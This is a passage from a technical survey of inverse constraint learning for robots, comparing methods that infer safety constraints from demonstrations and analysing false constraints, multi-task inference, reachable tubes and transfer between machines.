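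Both bounds assume that the learner solves step 2 exactly, and the same algebra shows how they change when it doesn't. If the learners exceed their limits by v on average, the safety bound grows to ε̄T + v, and running more rounds doesn't remove v. If a learner earns η less than the best policy available to it, it may earn η less than the expert. For a robot that scrapes along the walls but stays within its limit, the safety bound therefore still holds but the reward bound doesn't.

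Neither inequality measures false constraints. Both would hold even if the constraint forbade every place in the building that the person never entered, because the person's own route would still meet the limit and the robot could still match the person's reward.

### From one task to many

The guarantee still holds under such a sweeping ban, and single-task inference tends to produce one. The loop trains the constraint to pick up any difference between learner and expert, and an expert with only one task never visits most of the building. This is explicit in Gaurav and colleagues' convergence proof, where the idealised algorithm reaches the expert's policy because it eventually makes every other policy infeasible.

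Kim and colleagues address this by collecting demonstrations of several tasks that share one constraint and training that constraint on all of them together. Each task has its own reward and its own learner. The constraint player maximises the total difference between learners and experts across tasks, and may choose only constraints that every expert satisfies. If one person delivers to the print shop through the side corridor, the corridor appears in the expert data, and banning it is penalised even though the other nine people never go there.

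They tested this on their ten-goal maze, with two starting points for each goal. The true maze, on a ten-by-ten grid, has 36 wall cells and 64 open ones. Counting cells in their results gives:

| How they trained the constraint | Walls found (of 36) | Open cells banned (of 64) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On one task | 36 | 15 |
| On ten tasks separately, then averaged | 36 | 16 |
| On ten tasks separately, then took the maximum | 36 | 33 |
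| On ten tasks together | 36 | 0 |

All four constraints ban every real wall, so the methods differ only in what they wrongly ban. Averaging fails because most of the ten experts never visit a given side passage, so most of the ten constraints ban it. The maximum bans a cell if any one constraint does. Taking the minimum would wrongly allow a real wall if any single task gave no reason to ban it.

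In this experiment, a planner computed the learner's route through the maze exactly, and separately trained controllers only had to move the robot from cell to cell. The learner was therefore competent by design, and the 15 false walls come mostly from narrow demonstrations. The table shows that varied tasks fix that problem, but not how well they would remove false constraints caused by bad steering. If all ten learners scrape the walls and all ten experts keep to the middle, pooling the data doesn't change the ratio between them.

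The number of tasks needed depends on how precisely the constraint must be recovered. Kim and colleagues give a condition that guarantees the exact penalty in every state, up to an overall scale. It requires as many different optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, which is 400 even for a ten-by-ten grid with four moves. No expert's visitation frequencies may be a mixture of the others', and the constraint must keep each expert from earning a higher reward. The maze required only a correct yes or no for whether each cell was forbidden, and ten tasks were enough.

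They also prove a weaker result for new tasks drawn at random from the same source as the training tasks. With enough training tasks, the learned constraint gives policies that are, on average, nearly as safe as the experts and get nearly as much reward. The number of training tasks needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints, so a more flexible class needs more tasks. Because the guarantee holds only on average, the constraint could still make an individual task impossible.

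A builder who can choose the tasks may need fewer demonstrations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method that keeps a probabilistic model of the unknown constraint and repeatedly chooses the start and goal whose demonstration should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. For the delivery robot, this might mean asking the person to deliver something by way of the side corridor. If the person does so without hesitation, the corridor is allowed.

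### When the form of the constraint is known

Kim and colleagues also ran two tests on a single task with a four-legged walking robot called the ant. The hidden constraint capped the robot's speed at 0.75 in the first test and kept it on one side of a sloping line in the second. They collected 20 demonstrations from an expert they had trained with the true constraint, and restricted the learned constraint to a linear function of speed in the first test and of position in the second.

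The error in the learned speed limit fell from 0.249 after one round to 0.006 after ten, and the error in the slope of the line fell from 0.052 to 0.000. Both final policies earned more reward than the expert. The policy with the position constraint was also safer than the expert, while the one with the speed limit incurred slightly more penalty.

These are good recoveries, but the test gave an artifact little chance to appear. A linear function of speed doesn't take the ant's gait or posture as input, so the learner's stumbling could only shift the limit up or down. The result shows that the loop finds the right number when someone has already chosen the right measurement. Choosing the measurement is often the hard part, as with the rule against breaking plates.

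An inferred constraint can be wrong even when it has only one unknown parameter. Zhang and colleagues had two methods infer the position of a boundary that a simulated robot must not cross. The true position was −3 for both robots, a two-legged runner and an ant. Their own method, which solves for the value that makes one demonstration closest to optimal, found −2.98 for the runner and −2.05 for the ant. ICSDICE, an earlier method that compares visitation frequencies in two fixed sets of recordings, found −1.23 and −3.99. Its boundary therefore forbade too much for the runner and too little for the ant, although the constraint contained no neural network that could have caused the errors. Zhang and colleagues attribute their own method's error on the ant to demonstrations that were further from optimal.

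### How often inferred constraints match the true ones

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built the first common benchmark for these algorithms. They put known constraints into simulated worlds, trained experts to obey them, and gave recordings of the experts to four algorithms. On four layouts of a seven-by-seven grid, the recovered constraints differed significantly from the true ones and in most settings covered too much. Three of the four algorithms still produced policies that matched the expert's well. Two included a term to keep the constraint small, but the term had little effect.

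Their larger tests measured how often the resulting policy broke the true rule. With the benchmark's own algorithm, which learns a probability distribution over constraints, the policy broke the rule in 0% to 59% of runs, depending on which of five simulated robots it controlled. With an adversarial algorithm modelled on GAIL, the policy never broke the rule on three robots and always broke it on a fourth. On the ant, the GAIL-style algorithm had no violations but earned only about half as much reward as the benchmark's own algorithm, which had violations in 2% of runs. A false constraint would produce this pattern, but poor policy training could too. In a highway simulation, the GAIL-style algorithm again had the fewest violations of the speed and distance rules but by far the lowest rewards, partly because its car kept leaving the road.

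In the same year, Gaurav and colleagues measured the constraint directly by computing the average squared difference between the learned and the true constraint on two grids and two versions of a task in which a cart balances a pole. Their method scored between 0.02 and 0.08, the method of Anwar and colleagues between 0.11 and 0.27, and a GAIL-style method between 0.12 and 0.31. A network that outputs 0.5 everywhere scores 0.25 against any yes-or-no rule, so some of the learned constraints were no more accurate than a constant guess. On real highway data, both older methods also assigned high penalties to more of the states that the human drivers had been in than Gaurav and colleagues' method did. If those drivers were driving acceptably, such penalties are false constraints by definition.

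More recent tests have been harder. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) used 40 demonstrations per task from people at a keyboard, where most earlier work had used trained policies as experts. The tasks involve steering simulated vehicles around hazards, and the people never touched one. On a task whose only hazard was a boundary, the benchmark's own algorithm had a cost of about 5, compared with roughly 400 for unconstrained policies. On a task with scattered obstacles, it gave no safety benefit. On two tasks that required pressing buttons or pushing objects, it cut the cost substantially, but its task scores were far below zero, while the people scored well above zero. The researchers attribute the low scores to constraints that forbid too much. They ran each method only three times per task and did not compare the learned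 constraints with the true ones, so some of the failure may come from the policy training.

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested their method with neural constraints in continuous mazes. They measured the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover together. Their method averaged 0.707 over four mazes, against 0.425 for ICSDICE and 0.379 for an imitation method they adapted for the test. A route planner using their constraint spent 4% to 9% of its time in forbidden areas, compared with 14% to 21% for a planner using the ICSDICE constraint.

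Zhang and colleagues put the methods on a common scale by counting the 15% of positions with the highest penalty as forbidden in every case. The overlap figures therefore don't measure how much each method would forbid at its own threshold. A constraint that banned half the maze at its own threshold could still score well if its highest penalties were in the right places. The comparison shows that the new method puts the boundary in a better place, but detecting over-conservative constraints, the main fault reported in the 2022 benchmark, would need a different test.

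### Whether the constraint has to be right

Most of these mismatches would not trouble Kim and colleagues. They call exact recovery a red herring because it requires the right penalty for every action in every state, while a policy with a given reward has an incentive to visit only some states. A false ban on the far end of the building does no harm to a robot that never has a delivery there. The proof supports their argument for one machine with one task, as long as step 2 works.

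But a builder with only one task could often just imitate the expert. The main reason to learn a separate constraint is to reuse it on other tasks. When a new task sends the robot to the far end of the building, the false ban there matters, and the results on the original task did not reveal it.

Anwar and colleagues found that a learned constraint can work well on one robot and still forbid too much when reused on others. They trained an ant robot to respect a position limit with two methods, their own and a GAIL-style one, and both matched the expert. They then used the learned constraints to train two other robots, an ant with two disabled legs and a simple point-like robot that earns reward by circling the origin. With their own constraint, both new robots reached expert level. With the GAIL-style constraint, neither robot broke the rule, but both earned less than robots trained with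 no constraint, even though any violation ended a run. For the point-like robot, they had relearned the constraint from position alone, the only measurement it shares with the ant, so removing irrelevant inputs was not enough to prevent the excess bans. A new body also complicates reuse by changing which states a robot can escape from, but here the true rule was the same position limit for every robot, and the GAIL-style constraint forbade far more than that.

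## Choosing the behaviour to compare with the expert

Researchers learning a constraint can compare the expert with everything the learner does, but they can also discard the learner's bad runs, treat its runs as a mixture of allowed and forbidden behaviour, simulate the comparison behaviour, or use no comparison at all. This choice affects which false constraints the algorithm learns and which real ones it misses.

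| Compare the expert with | What the builders need | It forbids too much when | It misses a real limit when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only runs that earn more than the expert's | The expert's true reward | The reward leaves out something the expert cares about | Breaking the limit earns nothing extra |
| The learner's runs, treated as a mixture | A learner that resembles the expert wherever behaviour is allowed | The learner is clumsy | The threshold for a ban is too strict |
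| Simulated variations on the expert's runs | The reward and a model of the machine | The model predicts gains that don't exist | The simulated variations never reach it |
| Nothing | Varied demonstrations | Nobody demonstrated the behaviour | The chosen measurements leave out what matters |

### Keeping only runs that earn more

The expert has reason to avoid a run that earns less reward than its own, even if nothing prohibits that run. Chou and colleagues therefore use no learner. They start from a demonstration and sample only runs that earn more reward. Their sampler begins at one of these runs, picks a random direction in the space of possible runs, moves a random distance along it, and repeats. It stays among the higher-reward runs that the machine could physically carry out. A run that scrapes along a wall is included only if it also earns more than the demonstration, for example by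 taking a shortcut.

They then divide the space into cells and, as on the five-by-five grid, look for markings in which every better-scoring run passes through a forbidden cell and no demonstration does. To find which cells must be forbidden, they mark one cell at a time as allowed and check whether any consistent marking remains. If none does, that cell belongs to the constraint.

When the grid lines up with the true boundary and the sampled runs have closely spaced points, this procedure never produces a false constraint. It can with coarser sampling, and a few false cells appeared in a test with a simulated car.

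However, the procedure misses much of what is forbidden. It can prove that a state on a more efficient run is forbidden only if every other state on that run is known to be allowed. The forbidden state therefore has to lie within one time step of an allowed state. For the delivery robot, the procedure could prove that the stair edge is forbidden, but not the middle of the stairwell. Chou and colleagues also found that they couldn't prove any cells forbidden along long straight edges, because no shorter path there crosses just one forbidden cell. They filled the gaps with a preference for smooth shapes and recovered one U-shaped region exactly, but cells added this way aren't guaranteed to be forbidden. The grid also becomes impractical when many measurements describe a state.

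All of this depends on the assumed reward. Suppose the builders assume that the person steering the robot cares only about time, but the person also goes around a group of desks to avoid disturbing people. The sampler finds the faster route past the desks, and the algorithm bans part of it even though it is allowed. More demonstrations don't help if every driver avoids the desks. The algorithm can also miss a real constraint. If the assumed reward penalises sharp turns more than the person does, the stairwell shortcut may score no better than the usual route, and the sampler will discard the only evidence about the stairs.

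Some of these mistakes can be detected. If one driver does go past the desks, a higher-reward run may consist entirely of cells that demonstrations have shown to be allowed, and then no consistent marking exists. Chou and colleagues resolve such conflicts by deleting the higher-reward run. Counting the deletions is useful because each one means that the reward is wrong, a demonstration was far from optimal or the grid is too coarse.

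Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning General Continuous Constraint from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, avoid the grid by applying a reward filter to a trained learner. Their filter is looser than Chou and colleagues' rule. It keeps any run whose reward is at most one standard deviation below the average demonstration. Suppose the person's deliveries earn 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, so that a run needs at least 8.5 points to pass. If scraping along a wall loses 1 point, a robot that takes the usual route and scrapes the wall earns 9, and one that scrapes it on the way to the stairwell shortcut earns 13. Both runs pass, and the wall ends up among the negatives each time. The filter therefore removes disastrous runs but not runs with minor mistakes.

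### Treating the learner's runs as a mixture

A run that passes the filter still contains many harmless states, so Peng and Billard leave the learner's data unlabelled. They borrow from positive-unlabelled learning, a branch of machine learning for data in which some examples are labelled "positive" and the rest are unlabelled. Here the demonstrated states are the positives.

Let q(s) be the probability that a sample from state s came from a demonstration, which is one minus the classifier output p(s) used earlier. Let f be the share of all allowed samples that came from demonstrations. The method assumes that this share is the same in every allowed state. It follows that

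q(s) = f × (probability that s is allowed).

A state is more likely to be allowed than not when q(s) is above f/2. The builders can therefore train the ordinary classifier with the learner's data as negatives, then lower the threshold from 0.5 to f/2.

The method depends on the assumption, explained by Peng and Billard, that the expert and the learner should have similar state distributions everywhere outside the forbidden region. A clumsy learner violates this assumption. With f at 0.4, the value they give, the threshold is 0.2, and the method forbids any state that the learner visits at least four times as often as the expert. The clumsy delivery robot spends five times as long along the walls as the person, so the walls stay forbidden.

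Their settings for the two test tasks include thresholds of 0.2 and 0.05. At 0.05, the learner must visit a state 19 times as often as the expert before the method forbids it. That would allow the walls and the corridor but still forbid the stair edge, where the person never goes. Neither threshold can be an estimate of f/2. When the two data sets carry equal weight, demonstrations make up at least half of all allowed samples, so f is at least 0.5 and f/2 is at least 0.25. The researchers set the lower thresholds by hand as margins against false constraints, and a builder who doesn't know the true boundary would have to guess them.

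Once the learner avoids a forbidden area, later rounds contain no data from it, and the network may start allowing it again. Peng and Billard therefore keep a memory of forbidden states. After each round, they save the half of the newly forbidden states with the lowest q and reuse them as negatives in all later rounds. This takes less storage than keeping every old run and is meant to stop the forbidden area from growing too large. But the current constraint determines which states are saved. If the learner moves clumsily in one round and the constraint forbids the walls with high confidence as a result, that ban can persist here too.

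They tested the method on two tasks with a simulated point robot, using 20 demonstrations from a policy trained with the true constraint. In one task, the robot earns reward for following a wide circle but must stay between two walls. In the other, it must drive around a rectangular obstacle. Over five runs per task, the learned region overlapped the true one more than the region learned by Anwar and colleagues' method did, and the resulting policies broke the constraint less often. Without the memory, the overlap on the obstacle task fell twice during training. The learned regions were still partly wrong, though good enough to train a safe policy. Because the learner usually moved competently in these tasks, the tests give little evidence about how the method works when the learner is clumsy.

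Peng and Billard also reran Anwar and colleagues' code on a simulated running robot and found that a plain classifier recovered the constraint about as well as the more elaborate likelihood method. Anwar and colleagues had reported the classifier as worse because its policy earned less reward, but the reward was lower because of the threshold for counting violations. A classifier outputs about 0.5 in states that both expert and learner visit, and the policy training counted this as a partial violation. Since the violation budget was zero, the penalty kept growing. When Peng and Billard counted only outputs below 0.2 as forbidden, the reward rose to match the likelihood method's.

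### Generating the negatives

Each approach above needs either an exact model of the machine or a learner that can try forbidden things in a simulator. Counterfactual KKT, an October 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues, uses neither. They first train a neural network on the expert's recordings to predict the next state from the current state and action. The constraint is a second network, c(x, u), which should be positive for forbidden behaviour. It then learns from two sources.

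One source is the demonstrations themselves. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions are standard equations that the solution of a constrained optimisation problem must satisfy. In simplified form, at each step of an optimal run,

−∇r + λ∇c + (a term for the machine's dynamics) = 0, with c ≤ 0, λ ≥ 0 and λc = 0.

r is the reward, and λ measures how strongly the constraint opposes it. If a small change of course would have earned the expert more reward, the constraint must have opposed that change, and the condition λc = 0 allows this only when the expert is exactly at the boundary. For example, a person who drives close beside the stairwell, although cutting the corner would save time, shows where the boundary is. Zhang and colleagues train c to approximately satisfy the conditions at each recorded step separately. When they imposed the conditions on whole runs instead, training broke down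 numerically on two robots and rewards collapsed on the others.

The other source is simulation. The method takes 24 consecutive steps of a demonstration, adds random noise to the actions and predicts the outcome with the learned model. It does this 64 times and also runs the expert's actions through the same model. An altered run becomes a negative if its predicted reward, including an estimate of the reward after those 24 steps, is higher than the expert's.

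The justification is Chou and colleagues' argument about routes that outperform the expert's, applied to 24 steps instead of a whole run. The argument doesn't identify which step is forbidden, so training raises the average of c over all 24. Zhang and colleagues' proof assumes that the expert, the model and the estimate of later rewards are all perfect.

### Results against ICSDICE

ICSDICE, the earlier method that uses two fixed sets of recordings, searches for forbidden regions by constructing higher-reward behaviour from them. In tests on five simulated robot tasks, it used 50,000 expert transitions and 200,000 from policies that might break the rule, while Counterfactual KKT learned its constraint from the expert transitions alone. Zhang and colleagues then trained a policy with each constraint and counted the steps that broke the rule in each 1,000-step run. They also compared how much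 of the non-expert data their constraint and the true rule allowed.

| Robot and hidden limit | Violations, ICSDICE | Violations, Counterfactual KKT | Data truly allowed | Data the KKT constraint allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 77% | 68% |
| Ant, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 63% | 53% |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 45% | 24% |
| Runner, position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 51% | 36% |
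| Walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 26% | 20% |

Violations fell on all five tasks. The policy earned more reward than with ICSDICE on two of them and less on the other three. The researchers trained the policies for both methods on the non-expert data, so only the constraint learning avoided potentially unsafe recordings.

The last two columns show the false constraints that the maze tests could not measure. On all five tasks, the constraint allowed less of the data than was permissible. On the hopper it allowed 24% of the data when 45% was permissible, so it must have rejected at least 47% of the permissible data. For the other four tasks, that minimum ranges from 12% to 30%.

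Both sources of training data matter. A constraint trained only on the simulated negatives rejected everything on all five tasks, while one trained only on the KKT conditions allowed too much on four. Zhang and colleagues also tried what is essentially an ordinary comparison, training the network without the KKT equations to output low values on expert states and high values on simulated ones. This network allowed between 1% and 15% of the data, far below the true shares. So better negatives alone did not stop the network from banning nearly everything the expert hadn't done.

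### Whether the model's errors become a new artifact

The learned model is trained only on the expert's driving, but the method uses it to predict other driving. Suppose the person never touches a wall. The model may then predict that the delivery robot can slide along a wall at full speed, when it would actually scrape and slow down. If hugging the wall shortens the route, the predicted run earns more than the expert's and becomes a negative. The learned constraint again forbids the walls, this time because the model's prediction is wrong rather than because the learner steers badly.

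The method moves far from the recorded actions. On the five robot tasks, the noise has a standard deviation of 2, while actions must lie between −1 and 1. More than 60% of the altered action values therefore end up at one of the limits.

Zhang and colleagues' sensitivity analysis doesn't settle how much this matters. It covers a simpler version of their method, for constraints whose form the builders already know, and doesn't apply to neural constraints. Under certain smoothness conditions, a small change in the model's network weights shifts the recovered constraint by at most a constant times that change, plus smaller terms. The bound doesn't show how far the weights are from those of an accurate model.

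Their experiments provide more direct evidence, because they used the true rules to check the simulated runs that the method had selected as negatives. Depending on the task, 92% to 100% of the runs contained a violation and 75% to 100% of the individual states were forbidden, so most of the labels were correct. The check used states that the model had predicted, so it doesn't show whether the real robot would have reached them.

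Correct labels were also not enough. On the ant with limited joint speeds, every selected state was truly forbidden. Yet when tested on real, held-out states, the ordinary comparison of expert and simulated states scored a forbidden state above an allowed one only 44% of the time, slightly worse than chance. A network trained on the simulated states alone got this right 90% of the time, and the full method 62%. One plausible explanation is that the comparison taught the network to recognise the expert's recordings, so it rejected anything unfamiliar, whether or not it was forbidden. The results are consistent with such an artifact, but the researchers did not test for it directly.

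Errors in the reward clearly increased violations. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the exact reward with a network trained to predict it, violations rose on all five tasks, for example from 15.3 to 89.4 on the ant with limited joint speeds. On that ant and on the runner, the method now did worse than ICSDICE had. The KKT conditions depend on the reward's slope, which a network can get wrong even when it predicts the reward well. Training the network to match the true slope as well reduced violations on every task, but this is possible only when the true reward is already known.

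### Using no negatives

In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) use neither the learner's behaviour nor the reward. They collect demonstrations from several safe policies with different goals and record each policy's average total for each measurement, or feature. A new policy is acceptable if its list of totals is a weighted average of the demonstrated policies' lists.

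This is safe because they assume that each constraint limits a weighted sum of the features. Write J(π_i) for the cost of demonstrated policy i and ξ for the limit. A mixture with weights w_i that add up to 1 has the cost

w_1 J(π_1) + w_2 J(π_2) + … ≤ ξ,

since every J(π_i) is at most ξ. The demonstrators need not be optimal, and no learner's clumsiness can enter. Lindner and colleagues also prove that without further assumptions no larger set of policies is guaranteed to be safe.

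Lindner and colleagues guarantee that their method allows only what must be allowed, whereas Chou and colleagues guarantee that theirs forbids only what must be forbidden. Suppose the features are the shares of time spent in the four parts of the office. One person spends 5% of the time along the walls, another spends 3%, and neither touches the stairs. Lindner and colleagues' method then accepts only robots that spend between 3% and 5% of their time along the walls. It rejects a robot that needs 10% to pull up at more doors. It also rejects one that steers better than either person and spends only 2% there, because the demonstrations don't exclude a strange rule that requires some contact with walls.

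The method is less restrictive when it uses fewer features. If time at the stair edge is the only feature, the method accepts any robot that stays off the stairs. But if the builders leave that feature out, the guarantee no longer covers the stairs. More varied demonstrations also help, as they did in Kim and colleagues' maze. If the demonstrators are optimal and their goals come from the same source as the robot's later tasks, the reward lost through excessive caution shrinks to zero as demonstrations accumulate. However, the number of demonstrations needed can grow quickly with the number of features. In a driving simulation, the method produced safe driving, and its constraints carried over to new tasks.

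Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, drop the constraint as well. They train a policy to maximise reward while giving high probability to the expert's actions in the states the expert visited, with an automatically adjusted weight balancing the two. They tested it on a game in which the player tilts a board to roll a ball into a hole without crossing a line or a circle. With 40 demonstrations, the policy broke the rules 0.09 times per game, compared with 1.54 for Anwar and colleagues' method and 1.99 for a policy trained on reward alone. It earned somewhat less reward than either.

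Anwar and colleagues' method made most of its errors at the circle. Papadopoulos and Vouros attribute this to its classifier, which treated the space between two demonstrated routes around the circle as allowed, including the forbidden middle. Their own policy has no classifier that could make this mistake, but it also produces no rule that a builder could inspect or give to another robot, and it copies the expert's actions whether they came from a prohibition or a habit. The test games started from the same positions as the demonstrations, so they provide little evidence about performance in unfamiliar situations. With nine lines and circles to avoid, violations rose to 1.71 per game.

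The same two researchers tried to handle unfamiliar states in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*. Their 2026 method estimates how likely each state is to appear in demonstrations. Where that probability is low, it replaces the task reward with a penalty and caps the state's estimated value. The method infers no explicit constraint, but its probability estimate comes from a discriminator that treats all the learner's runs as negative examples, so a learner that performs poorly can still make harmless states look unsafe.

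On the four vehicle tasks with human demonstrations, it cut the cost of violations by 30% to 92% compared with a policy trained on reward alone, but it also earned much less reward. When driving to a goal around obstacles, it scored 5.3, compared with 27.5 for the unconstrained policy and 11.4 for the human demonstrators. On the two tasks that involved pressing buttons or pushing objects, its average score was below zero. The human demonstrations showed that following the rules did not require giving up so much reward.

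## Reusing an inferred constraint on another machine

A learned constraint can be wrong for another robot even if the learner made no mistakes and the demonstrations covered every safe situation. The expert had to avoid some situations only because the brakes and steering of the machine used in the demonstrations couldn't get it out of them. The learned constraint forbids those situations too, but a machine that stops faster may not need to avoid them.

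### A car that cannot stop in time

Suppose a car is heading for a tree on a road too narrow for it to swerve. The failure set contains the states that are themselves failures, here those in which the car touches the tree. A car 20 metres from the tree and moving at 20 m/s isn't in this set. But if its brakes can slow it by at most a = 8 m/s², it needs v²/(2a) = 400/16 = 25 metres to stop, so it will hit the tree whatever the driver does.

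The backward reachable tube contains every state from which the machine can no longer avoid failure, along with the failure set itself. For this car, the tube is every combination of distance d and speed v with d < v²/(2a). If wind or ice can also move the car, a state is in the tube when no way of driving is certain to avoid the tree.

The tube for the same tree depends on the car. A car whose worn brakes slow it at only 4 m/s² takes 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so its tube reaches twice as far back.

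### Why a perfect learner finds the tube

Qadri and colleagues first prove that forbidding the tree gives the same best policies as forbidding the tube, because both bans permit the same policies. Once a car is in the tube, nothing can guarantee that it will miss the tree, so a policy that is certain never to hit the tree never enters the tube. A policy that never enters the tube also never hits the tree, because the tree is part of the tube.

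This requires a violation budget of zero. If the rule allowed one second per trip in forbidden states, the bans would differ, because the doomed car above spends about 1.4 seconds in the tube before it hits anything.

An expert who obeys one ban therefore drives just like an expert who obeys the other, and we can't tell from the demonstrations which ban the expert had in mind. Qadri and colleagues' main theorem is that an ideal version of the ICL loop, with an entropy bonus and an exact solution at each step, returns the larger ban after a single round. The learner starts without a constraint and explores everywhere, including inside the tube, while the expert never enters it. The ratio of the learner's visitation frequency to the expert's is thus infinite throughout the tube, even 20 metres from the tree.

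The theorem also relies on the assumption that the expert visits every safe state. The algorithm cannot distinguish a safe state that the expert never visits from a forbidden one.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* shows this with a simulated robot that can stop instantly, so its tube is no larger than the obstacle it must avoid. The learned constraint correctly covered the obstacle. It also forbade the area further out, because of where the demonstrations clustered (around the obstacle) and not because of the robot's physical limits.

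### An agile car and a clumsy one

To test the theorem, Qadri and colleagues simulated a car whose state is its position and heading. The car moves forward at a speed of 0.6 unless the driver intervenes. The driver can change the speed and turn the car, each by up to 1.5 on an agile version and 0.7 on a clumsy one. A disturbance can push the car at up to 0.6 along each axis. The true constraint is a round obstacle of radius 1.

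These limits explain why the tubes differ. The agile car, when facing the obstacle, can reverse at 0.9, slightly faster than the strongest push, which reaches about 0.85 when the push acts along both axes. The clumsy car can reverse at only 0.1, so it has to turn away first, and it may not have time to do that close to the obstacle.

The researchers trained experts that knew where the obstacle was, collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals, and ran the multi-task version of the ICL loop. They also computed each car's true tube numerically on a grid of eight million states. The clumsy car had the larger tube. On their maps, each learned constraint resembled the tube of the car that gave the demonstrations.

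The match is only approximate. The researchers counted a state as forbidden when the network's output, on a scale from −1 to 1, exceeded 0.6. An ideal network's output exceeds 0.6 for any state the learner visits more than four times as often as the expert, which is a much looser standard than the infinite ratio in the proof.

The paper also reports accuracy, precision, recall and F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over three random seeds. It presents these scores as support for the theorem, but according to the caption, they compare the inferred constraint with the failure set, not the tube. The two sets are nearly the same for the agile car. For the clumsy car, however, a constraint that matched the tube perfectly would lose precision, the share of flagged states that are really forbidden, because every flagged state outside the obstacle would count as an error. The maps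 are therefore better evidence for the theorem, though they cover only one simple system.

Qadri and colleagues point out that earlier experiments mostly used agile machines, for which the tube and the failure set are almost the same. This gave the impression that ICL always recovers the failure set.

### Moving a constraint in each direction

Qadri and colleagues deduce what happens when one machine uses a constraint learned from another, but they did not train policies with exchanged constraints.

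If the demonstrations come from a machine agile enough to escape from anywhere outside the failure set, the learned constraint is the failure set. By the lemma, this constraint doesn't make a less agile machine over-cautious. That machine has to brake earlier, as it would under any correct constraint. A policy trained over whole trips can learn when to brake, but a filter that only checks whether the next move enters the failure set would intervene too late.

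A constraint learned from the car with worn brakes is too strict for the car with good brakes. Thirty metres from the tree, it limits the car to 15.5 m/s, although the car could stop in time from up to 21.9 m/s.

In the third case Qadri and colleagues describe, a moderately agile machine gives the demonstrations and a clumsy one uses the constraint. They conclude that the clumsy machine will again avoid states where it could have stayed safe, but this doesn't follow from their assumption that the moderate machine's tube lies inside the clumsy machine's tube. From any state outside its own tube, the clumsy machine can stay outside that tube forever, which also keeps it out of the smaller one. The inferred constraint therefore rules out no state where the clumsy machine could have stayed safe. In the braking example, the car with worn brakes needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s whether the constraint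 covers only the tree or also the 25 metres the better car needs to stop. An exact tube is too strict only for a machine that can escape from more situations than the demonstrator could.

Anwar and colleagues successfully transferred a constraint from the ant robot to one with two disabled legs. This was the easy direction, because the theory predicts no loss when the new robot is less agile, as the damaged one presumably was.

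A constraint may still carry over better than a learned correction to the reward that makes unsafe behaviour unattractive. The correction is simpler to learn, but Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) find in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it may fail to keep a policy safe in a new environment, and that transferring a constraint instead can reduce this problem.

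Whether a constraint transfers also depends on the measurements used to define it. Qadri and colleagues compare the failure set to a reward function and the tube to a value function, which gives the total reward a machine can expect from each state onward. A value function makes planning easier but depends on what the machine can do. Rewards often transfer because researchers define them on features that mean the same for every machine, and Qadri and colleagues suggest trying the same with constraints. For the car, such a feature might be contact with the tree rather than distance and speed.

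Experiments by Lindner and colleagues on small grids fit this suggestion. Their constraints limited how often an agent could visit certain cells, and a visit to a cell means the same thing however the agent moves. An imitation baseline matched their method on the original task and on a new task, but became unsafe when the effects of the agent's actions changed.

### Intersecting constraints from several machines

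Qadri and colleagues also propose removing the machine's limits from the constraint by collecting demonstrations on several machines, learning a constraint from each, and taking the minimum of these constraints in every state. The result forbids a state only if all the learned constraints do, so it is the intersection of the tubes.

With the two cars on the narrow road, the intersection is the tube of the car with better brakes, and the other car's demonstrations add nothing. The method is more useful when the machines have different strengths. On a wider road, one car might avoid the tree by braking hard and another by turning sharply, and the intersection would allow every state from which either could escape. The intersection shrinks to the failure set only if each state outside the failure set is one that some machine can escape. No ordinary car can stop from 20 m/s within a metre, so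 being a metre from the tree at that speed would stay forbidden however many cars the builders tried.

The minimum also has the errors of the most permissive constraint. Suppose five learned constraints each have an independent 5% chance of missing a certain dangerous state. The intersection allows that state if at least one constraint misses it, and the chance of this is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

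As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of this remedy for constraints. The closest work, *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), concerns rewards. It gives conditions under which a reward learned from at least two experts carries over to any machine, provided that actions have sufficiently different effects on the experts' own machines. With one expert, the result covers only small changes to the machine.

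Collecting demonstrations on many machines takes considerable resources. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that chooses the machines during data collection. It first cycles through all the available dynamics to get a reliable initial estimate of the reward, then chooses the dynamics expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty most. In the paper's experiments, this significantly reduced the number of demonstrations needed.

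A few well-chosen machines might also be enough for constraints, though these results don't establish that. A reward can influence what an expert does in every state it visits. But a safe expert never enters its own tube, so its demonstrations don't show which states inside the tube are failures and which only lead to one.

### When the tube is the useful answer

The tube can be more useful than the failure set to a builder who will use the constraint on the same kind of machine. Qadri and colleagues argue that it should speed up policy training, because only a subset of policies obey the constraint and finding the best safe one should therefore take fewer samples. Safety filters for robots also need something like the tube.

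One common filter uses a control barrier function B, which assigns a number to each state x and is at least zero where the machine should stay. The filter changes the main controller's action as little as possible, subject to

dB/dt + α(B) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. B may fall while it is large, but not below zero. This works only if the machine always has an action that satisfies the condition. For the car, B can't simply be the distance to the tree, because at high speed and close range no amount of braking would stop it from falling below zero. The largest region in which a machine can stay forever is everything outside its tube.

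*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* first learns a constraint, then uses it to label states in simulated runs as safe or unsafe, and trains the barrier function B on those labels. It tests the resulting filters on four simulated systems, and also trains filters on the same data with the true labels.

| System | Collisions, learned labels | Collisions, true labels | Goals reached, learned labels | Goals reached, true labels |
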